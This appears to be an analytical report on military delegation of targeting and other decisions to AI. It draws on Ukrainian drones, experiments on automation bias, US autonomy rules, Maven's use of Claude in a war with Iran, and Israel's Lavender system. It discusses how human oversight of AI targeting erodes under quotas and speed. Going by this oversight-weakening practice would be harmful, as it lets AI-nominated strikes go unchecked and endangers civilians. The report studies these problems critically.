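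The evidence is better on service identity, since several services in the historical comparisons welcomed technology that helped their leading branch and neglected technology that threatened it. Horowitz sees the same pattern in the US Air Force, which is dominated by fighter pilots and has been relatively hesitant to invest in drones. Officers also value their independence for its own sake. Arceneaux quotes the political scientist Richard Betts: "Military leaders prefer poverty with autonomy to wealth with dependency." A forecaster should therefore expect services to delegate support work first and to resist delegating the kinds of decisions their generals built their careers on. Service identity is a better predictor of which decisions a service will delegate than of how many.

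Technical education probably helps officers match delegation to the task, but it doesn't clearly change how much they delegate. An officer who understands how a model learned to recognize tanks can let it run in conditions like those in its training data and switch it off in fog or snow. Goldfarb and Lindsay want junior personnel to be able to judge whether the data behind a prediction is reliable, and even to reprogram systems in the field. Petrov, who rejected the Soviet false alarm of 1983, had that kind of knowledge, while the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned mainly by drill. Both cases are consistent with this effect of education, but they differ in almost every other respect.

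Aversion to casualties encourages a military to replace soldiers with machines. According to Horowitz, AI appeals to democracies because it reduces the risk to their soldiers, and to rich countries with small populations because it saves labor. But a military can keep soldiers out of danger without delegating decisions. A remotely piloted drone, for example, protects its pilot while leaving the pilot in charge. Protecting the pilot can require delegation when jamming cuts the connection, because the drone must then either decide for itself or fail. Aversion to killing civilians discourages delegation, since the military has more to lose from the machine's mistakes.

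### Ukraine

Ukraine is a test of how far need can override culture. Its army inherited Soviet habits of central command and had been trying to replace them for years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. It is also short of soldiers, and *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold.

The spread of AI guidance has followed the spread of jamming. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away. The pilot, called Mex, said that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it". The newsletter Trench Art dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range explosive drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. By October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) had described growing use of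 AI drones and explained why jamming may be losing its effect.

Autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS. If one drone in five hits its target without autonomous navigation, a unit would need about 50 drones to hit ten targets. With it, the unit would need between 13 and 17. A commander who is short of drones and pilots therefore has an obvious reason to use it, whatever the army's traditions.

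Ukraine has delegated less to AI than talk of autonomous drones suggests. According to the Ukrainian defense ministry, as reported in *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), onboard computers take over from manual guidance for the final approach, find the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, and identify military equipment in live video. Valle (2026) writes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still fly the drones manually until the last stretch, and that full autonomy may be possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

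Ukrainian reports differ on how much the operator still does. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), quotes someone who says a person may not even see the target when the AI has already marked it from a kilometer away. The news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, reported in September 2026 that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. Both can be true, because a pilot may choose the area and accept the target while relying on the software to identify it.

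A typical strike of this kind would get different marks on the delegation grid at different steps. The pilot approves the strike, so a human is in the loop for that decision. During the attack, the human is out of the loop once jamming cuts the link, because nobody can then abort. Identification is formally in the loop, but a pilot who can't see the target clearly can't independently check the software, so the effective mark belongs further right.

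Need explains the timing better than culture does. By 2025 jamming had become worse and the software had become good enough, while Ukrainian officers' beliefs about trust had not suddenly changed. The earlier numerical example gives the same result. If jamming triples the delays, the lieutenant's delay loses 12 points and headquarters' loses 27. The software then loses the fewest points overall for all three armies, including the one that distrusts it. That assumes the enemy cannot fool the software. If decoys raised its error rate above 13 percent, the army that trusts its lieutenants would return the decision to them. According to CSIS, newer software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive people, but the models need continual updates as the Russians adapt.

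Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) considers whether Rosen was wrong to think that wartime favors small adaptations over major innovation. AI guidance spread far faster than a generation of officers could rise through the ranks. But because it steers drones over the last kilometer, helping pilots do what they were already doing, Rosen could reasonably call it adaptation. Letting drones choose which targets matter would be harder to describe that way. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eventually eliminate human targeting.

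Ukraine shows that need can quickly produce one kind of delegation, but culture may also have an effect there. A better test would compare Ukrainian brigades that use the same drones and face similar jamming, to see whether more trusting commanders let pilots use the software differently.

### Germany

Germany's declared policy on autonomous weapons is cautious, even though mission command, which depends on trust in subordinates, began in the Prussian army. This suggests that such trust does not necessarily carry over to machines. In their 2018 and 2021 coalition agreements, Germany's governing parties rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and called for an international ban on them. In United Nations talks in 2022, Germany joined France and several other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command,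 and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

This policy leaves considerable room for automation because it excludes only weapons that no human controls and does not require a person to approve every shot. Germany operates Patriot batteries, which can fire automatically while a crew supervises. A weapon that steers itself to a target a soldier has chosen would also have a human in its chain of command. The statements are government commitments that later governments can change, and they are poor evidence of what German crews would do under attack.

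German military law suggests one reason trust in officers might not transfer to software. Soldiers must refuse an order that would make them commit a crime, and they may refuse one that violates human dignity. A German commander who gives a lieutenant freedom of action can therefore assume that the lieutenant has a conscience as well as an understanding of the aim. *Meaningful Human Command* questions whether all the principles of mission command can apply to machines. Trust may be the hardest to transfer, because software that follows every instruction will also carry out bad instructions.

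Germany's caution fits the substitution thesis, because leaders who trust their lieutenants have less need to replace them with AI. But there are simpler explanations. Germany is not fighting for survival, its parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, and the memory of Nazi crimes makes military power a sensitive subject. NATO has also made mission command its overarching command philosophy, so the doctrine cannot explain why many countries that officially share it have very different policies on AI.

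Germany's peacetime policy does not show whether military need would outweigh organizational culture under a serious threat. Comparing German forces before and after such a threat would help answer this. If need dominates, forces facing heavy jamming would probably adopt automatic guidance for the final approach within months, as Ukraine did. If culture still matters, they would probably keep people choosing targets for longer than similarly threatened armies do.

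### Direction and confidence

The table gives the expected direction of each feature's effect when the others stay the same. Confidence refers to the direction of the effect, not its size. Wartime need and suitable data are not cultural features, but the table includes them for comparison.

| Feature | Expected effect on delegation to machines | What could weaken or reverse it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
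| Trust in subordinates | More AI in junior units, less need for AI that replaces their judgment | Trust that depends on conscience or shared experience | Low to moderate |
| Fear of coups | More AI under the leader's control, less in junior units | Distrust of the people who build and maintain it | Low to moderate |
| Tolerance of error | More, starting with minor decisions | A mistake that kills friendly forces or many civilians | Low |
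| Personal accountability | Less under the rules, possibly more in practice | Inquiries that excuse officers who overrule the machine | Low |
| Service identity | More for support work, less for the work of the leading branch | Fear of defeat, or civilian pressure | Moderate to high |
| Technical education | Better matched to the task, with no clear change in the total | Too little time to use the knowledge | Low to moderate |
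| Aversion to losing soldiers | More uncrewed weapons, and more delegation where links fail | Reliable links that keep remote pilots in charge | Moderate |
| Clear goals and good data | More | An enemy that changes its behavior | Moderate to high |
| Wartime need | More, often within months | Software that the enemy can easily fool | High |

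## What experiments with soldiers and officers show

Whether a commander delegates a decision to a lieutenant or to software depends partly on how much the commander trusts each. Researchers have begun to measure this trust by asking cadets and officers to make military decisions with information or advice from a machine. On the whole, participants are warier of AI than warnings about automation bias would suggest. But the studies test individuals, which limits their use for forecasting what an institution will do.

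### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested whether future army officers follow bad AI advice more often than other young people do. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part. All were taking a compulsory international relations course, which offered a tiny amount of extra credit for taking part, and 45 percent of those invited completed the survey.

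The comparison group came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Horowitz and Kahn had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. For the new study, the researchers selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The earlier study had found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little more trusted it too much, and this excess trust leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

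Each participant saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, participants then received advice that they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

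To measure errors, they used only the five easier pictures, in which participants could check the advice against a guide:

| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
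| Correct answers in the practice round | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate automation bias because they include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could make the error of following wrong advice. The cadets' 20 errors were 3.9 percent of all 516 trials, but about half the trials had wrong advice, and the error rate in those was about 8 percent. The adjusted estimates count only trials with wrong advice and control for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

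The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The cadets' 229 rejections would amount to almost nine in ten of the trials in which the AI was right, yet the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly unaided. The count therefore probably includes many cases in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the AI. The figures don't show that cadets refuse good advice nearly half the time, or that military training has no effect on algorithm aversion.

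The practice scores are the most serious problem with the comparison. The public scored 52 percent, about what they would have got by guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice, so some of the gap may come from the cadets' greater skill at the task. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score based on five pictures measures skill only roughly and is weak evidence of how hard someone tried later.

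The three-year gap between the surveys is probably less serious. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The aircraft were the same, and Kahn and colleagues doubt that the average person's understanding of AI had changed much, though that is debatable, especially for university students. Going by the 2024 study, students who had gained a little experience since 2022 might trust AI more, and those who had gained a lot might trust it less.

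Nationality might also explain part of the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample combined people from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. American students surveyed in 2025 would have made a better comparison group.

The most useful result for a forecaster may be that the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. The young public hardly reacted to either description. The cadets' response is sensible, but officers usually can't test a targeting system themselves and have to rely on what the army tells them. An army that certifies software carelessly could therefore lead even well-trained officers into automation bias.

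### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a more realistic task. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The project compared reactions to target intelligence from AI and from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

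Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than AI, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky (2026) notes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

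The researchers call this result algorithm aversion, but it shows that participants held intelligence from software to a higher standard than intelligence from people, not that they rejected correct advice. Whether the higher standard was a mistake depends on which source is more accurate. If the software misidentifies more buildings than human analysts do, an officer should approve fewer strikes based on its intelligence.

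The experiments also can't rule out automation bias in someone who uses such a system every day. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors from this bias when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may be much less careful than a participant using the system for the first time.

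Explanations matter for forecasting because a military can choose what its software displays. Suppose two armies have equally wary officers, but one army's software shows only a target and a confidence score, while the other's also shows the intercepted calls and drone images behind the recommendation. The second army's officers would probably approve more of the strikes its software recommends, and a forecaster who knew only the officers' attitudes would miss this difference.

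More approvals are not necessarily better. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This should help them notice, for example, that a suspect's phone now belongs to someone else. But three convincing details can make a wrong target seem correct. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

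Vengefulness toward the adversary was also associated with higher strike approval, according to a reader's notes on the paper at Schneier on Security. Such feelings could change quickly after an attack, even if the military's organizational culture stayed the same.

### Senior officers at American war colleges

Officers at the US Army's war colleges may soon decide what the Army buys, which cadets will not do for many years. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. Paul Lushenko asked them to imagine the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the scenario, in which nine features of the technology varied at random.

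The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so that one step on the original scale equals 0.25. The table shows how much trust changed, on average, when one feature changed:

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a human | −0.09 |
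| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Platform | Ground or space instead of air | No clear change |
| Other countries using it | Rivals, allies or partners | No clear change |

The remaining feature was how many friendly soldiers the technology saved. Trust was lowest when it saved the fewest, but Lushenko found that officers gave more weight to civilian deaths.

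Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, lowering trust by more than a full step on the five-point scale. Full autonomy lowered it by about a third of a step. Average trust was still 0.59 in fully autonomous systems, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 0.5, and 0.47 in the systems that killed the most civilians.

The officers' ratings suggest that they would prefer human involvement but might accept full autonomy if the system were precise and killed few civilians. They were warier of fully autonomous strikes than of autonomy in general. Their written comments were harsher and, read alone, might suggest that they would block autonomous weapons. One officer wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight."

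Rivals' use of the technology did not clearly affect trust, although fear of falling behind is a common argument for military AI. In Ukraine, need sped up the use of AI guidance. Both findings make sense if need influences delegation mostly through shortages and orders from above. An officer can use a system every day because there is no alternative, without trusting it more than before.

For now, Lushenko's survey is better evidence about trust in battlefield systems than about trust in AI for campaign planning or for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. Its scenario describes technology that an army uses in a war, and features such as platform and precision suit a drone better than software that advises a general on whether to escalate. Lushenko does present the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, arguing that senior officers probably apply similar considerations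 at every level of war, and invites skeptics to test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

Officers in the survey also knew in advance how many civilians would die and how much the technology would help. In reality, they would have to estimate these from tests and the manufacturer's claims, probably while tired and under pressure. Trust in a technology can also depend on who is in danger. Brookings' *Trust but verify* cites a 2017 finding by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground troops were under fire, though drone operators disputed the finding.

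These officers' views bear more directly on institutional policy than cadets' views do, because the officers will help decide which systems to develop and how to train people to use them. But Lushenko notes that the officers may have to adopt AI if political leaders and senior commanders order it.

### Australian cadets with a remote weapon

The West Point and Israeli participants had to decide whether to believe an adviser. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested what happens when soldiers can also watch the target themselves. In their 2024 experiment, 81 trainee officers from all three Australian services played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. The rules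 allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

In some clips, a person carrying either a rifle or a camera walked out of a cabin toward a friendly soldier. In others, a man or woman passed by with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of real object-recognition software, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, but the object the person carried often did. In the cabin clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera, meaning they shot people who posed no threat. A correct label should have helped prevent this kind of error.

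The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The cadets may also have trusted their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the labels.

The result probably applies best to a gunner with a clear view of a person, and much less to an officer choosing among hundreds of buildings on a list. The officer often can't see the evidence directly, so ignoring the software might leave no basis for a choice. Effective delegation is therefore likely to be higher where people see mainly processed information, even if everyone is equally skeptical of AI.

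### Why cautious soldiers can still delegate heavily

News reports suggest that people scrutinize military AI far less in practice than they did in these experiments. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that Israeli operators approved some AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. The experiments and the reports could both be right, because participants in an experiment decide how cautious to be, while officers at work have to follow procedures and meet quotas and deadlines that their superiors set.

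The number of recommendations alone can outweigh a reviewer's caution. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. A very skeptical reviewer who rejected 60 percent of the system's targets would still approve 20 a day, or 7,300 a year, 73 times as many as the human-led process finds. The AI system would then find nearly all of the targets that the military attacks, even though the reviewer may be strongly averse to it.

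Headquarters can limit that caution further with a quota. If it demands 40 approved targets a day from the same 50, the reviewer can reject only ten, no matter how many look doubtful, and may stop looking for problems after the tenth rejection. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less opportunity to deliberate when a military associates success with the speed and scale of its targeting.

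Procedures can have the same effect without including a number. An officer may be able to approve a target with one click but have to write a page to reject it. Headquarters also sets the minimum confidence level for the software's output and decides how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The NZ Herald reported that Israel loosened the limit on civilian deaths in Gaza. Under a looser limit, even a conscientious reviewer will approve strikes they would have rejected before.

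Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish automation bias in the operator from errors that result when standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute those errors to the organization's decisions. Better training for individual officers would do little to reduce them. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with experiments on teams, which could include a superior who gives orders and sets output targets.

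Institutions can also restrict AI that their members trust. In 2003, many Patriot crews trusted their system, but the Air Force still barred them from firing without its permission. A survey of the crews' trust one week would have poorly predicted how much they delegated to Patriot the next.

An article from Georgia Tech (2026) argues more broadly that organizational factors explain the successes and failures of decision-support systems in war better than technology does, and that AI can amplify an organization's biases. The argument relies on historical cases, such as the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, so it is hard to say how much more organizational factors explain. But the argument is consistent with the difference between the experiments and reported practice. Experiments can help estimate how often a reviewer will accept a recommendation under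 particular rules, but forecasters also have to predict the rules, and evidence about staffing, deadlines and promotion is likely to help them more with that than a survey of trust.

### No common test across countries

None of these four studies gave officers from several countries the same task. Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study covered nine countries, but its participants were members of the public. Lushenko wrote in 2026 that researchers lacked evidence on how cultural differences might shape militaries' trust in AI. He cited research suggesting that senior British officers consider much the same factors as American ones, but that research was a separate study and did not compare the two groups directly.

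The results differ by country. Israeli personnel preferred intelligence from humans, American cadets treated human and AI advice similarly, and Australian cadets seemed to ignore the AI labels. These differences might reflect military culture, but the tasks were also very different. The Israelis were deciding whether to approve strikes that could kill civilians, the Americans were sorting pictures of aircraft, and the Australians could see the person they might shoot.

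So far, these experiments give forecasters no good reason to predict more delegation in one country than in another, though they don't show that militaries are alike either. Any adjustment for a particular military's culture should be modest and has to rest on other evidence, such as its history with earlier automated systems.

A better test would give the same replica targeting system to officers of similar rank in countries such as the United States, Israel and Germany. It would include at least two services from each country, to separate organizational culture from nationality, and vary the time limit and the commander's instructions. If a shorter deadline changed approval rates much more than nationality or service did, forecasters would learn more from studying deadlines than attitudes.

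Such a test would need many officers. If 80 from each country made one decision each, approval rates near 50 percent would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A study of that size would probably miss a smaller cultural difference, which could still matter a great deal in a war with thousands of strikes.

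## Delegation in practice in the United States and Israel

No researcher has given officers from several countries the same test, so the nearest substitute is to compare what militaries with similar software have done in war. The United States and Israel are probably the best-documented cases. Both have used AI to nominate targets in large air campaigns, have military lawyers who advise on strikes, and maintain that people make the decisions. But most of the public evidence about the United States consists of rules, exercises and official statements, while much of the evidence about Israel comes from intelligence officers speaking anonymously, so some of the apparent difference between the two countries may be due to the sources.

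### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify which levels are appropriate.

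The directive classifies weapons by what a person does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets itself. If an operator can watch and stop it, the directive classes it as operator-supervised. These categories roughly match having a human in, out of and on the loop, though according to Just Security, people routinely confuse them.

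In the United States, an autonomous weapon needs senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary of defense for policy must approve it both times, along with the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The weapon must also work against an enemy who adapts to it. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

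Semi-autonomous weapons need no such approval. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. Patriot and Phalanx appear to fall into this second group.

For at least a decade, nobody used the approval process. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed in 2022 that this was still true. In August 2023, another official said the process had started but the details were classified. The services may have had little interest in autonomous weapons before then, or may have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions. The review blocked nothing in those years,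 though the prospect of it may have deterred some people.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. In Patriot's automatic mode, for example, the human is on the loop rather than in it.

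On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but as of early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

Congress may also put parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would require a way to stop each weapon, records of how it selects targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its testing provisions rely on an office whose budget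 the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Little of this applies to the software that nominates targets, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. If a program picks out a building and a crew then fires an ordinary guided missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous and the program is probably outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon system. Until it does, ordinary targeting procedures will mostly govern the most important decisions the US military delegates to AI.

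### From sensor to commander in Maven

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the main American example. Katrina Manson described it in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), and Emelia Probasco studied its use by one Army headquarters in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Satellites, drones and radars feed their data into a shared map, which also marks friendly units and places that forces must not hit. Algorithms search the images and draw boxes around possible targets. An analyst accepts or rejects each box. Officers then match accepted targets with weapons, with the software's help, and check the danger to civilians. A commander then approves the strike, and the order goes to the unit that will fire.

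A person acts at several points in this sequence, so under the rules Maven's role is only advisory. In practice, how much it decides depends on the analyst at the first step. One operator described the work to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

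Probasco studied the headquarters of the 18th Airborne Corps, which had worked directly with Maven's engineers since 2020. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people roughly matched the output of the cell of more than 2,000 that ran targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss.

If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. At that rate, a ten-minute check of every target would take 167 people. The corps isn't necessarily neglecting checks, since many of the 2,000 people in 2003 were moving information between systems, and that work can be cut without losing any judgment. But the comparison is between exercises and a war, and it measures output, so it can't show whether the smaller cell made more mistakes.

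Manson reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. At those rates, an analyst who accepted all of Maven's identifications would have made the corps faster but less accurate at recognizing tanks. Newer models are probably much better.

### The war with Iran and the Minab school

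The American war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was Maven's largest known test. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven was by then running Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, and that it helped generate and rank targets. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. "Helped orchestrate" could mean anything from summarizing intelligence to deciding which targets came first.

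Even at a thousand attacks in a day, or one every 86 seconds, people could have had time to think about each target. With seven reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could get ten minutes of one reviewer's time. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, when they had far more time. The pace is a reason to ask for review times, but they can't be inferred from it.

Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake and says the school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date.

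Critics of AI targeting cite the strike as a warning, but whether AI contributed is disputed. An old record could also have misled a targeting staff that had no AI. Someone may have put the building on a list years earlier and never checked it again. Or Maven may have found the old record and ranked it highly, and an officer may have approved it without opening a recent image. Only the second scenario involves automation bias. To determine which happened, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the building, when, and which images the reviewers saw.

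In either version, a person approved this strike if the Pentagon is right that a person approves every strike. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### GenAI.mil

Far more US service members use AI for paperwork than for targeting. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial language models, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). Posters in the Pentagon read "I want YOU to use AI".

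Nichols, the War on the Rocks contributor who runs AI agents at home, objects to the word "use" because he wants the department to treat agents as subordinates. The two Scale AI executives who complained about "clever junior staffers" made a similar criticism as vendors. If they are right, GenAI.mil has spread AI very widely but the department has delegated little to it, and a forecaster who judged delegation by the number of users would badly overestimate it.

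Nichols's own evidence also suggests why officers might hesitate to delegate. He cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which one model completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A lieutenant who succeeds at hard tasks can probably do easy ones too, but a commander who assumed the same of software would sometimes trust it with the wrong task. Nichols proposes certifying agents task by task, which fits the earlier finding that West Point cadets responded to how well an adviser had been tested.

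### What political leaders want

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence about political leaders but poor evidence about officers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions, including declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain. At about the same time, Maven was running Anthropic's model Claude in the war with Iran.

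Courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

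Trump's June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or change an AI system that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

These leaders clearly don't want a company to decide what the military may do with AI. They could still want an officer to approve every strike, as the Pentagon says it does. But they worked hard to remove a limit on fully autonomous weapons, so they presumably want to keep the option of using them. Evidence about officers might instead be a request from a targeting cell for something the contract ruled out, or a unit that chose not to automate a step when it had permission to.

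Hegseth has also tried to change the officers' incentives. On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with new career paths for specialists in autonomy (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7.

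Rosen would probably consider the career paths the important part. But he expected senior officers to create such paths, and a civilian created these, as Posen's theory predicts. The next defense secretary could abolish the command before any of its lieutenants become colonels.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used AI to find targets on a large scale before the United States did. The two best-known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Most of the public detail comes from two articles by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023) on Gospel and *"Lavender"* (2024) on Lavender.

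Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham how the AI system Lavender worked in the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's October 7, 2023 attack. It scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Officers set a cutoff, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 names. A second system signaled when a target had gone home, where the air force could bomb him, often with his family there.

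Some of these officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve 180 names an hour. The check would catch the error if the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not if it had marked a male police officer, a militant's male relative or a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The disagreement is partly about words, since software that cross-references sources and produces a score could reasonably be described either way. The disagreement about the checks is more important. A unit under pressure can skip a check that the rules require, so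 the military could be accurately describing its orders while the officers accurately describe what they did. Without logs, outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second reviews were.

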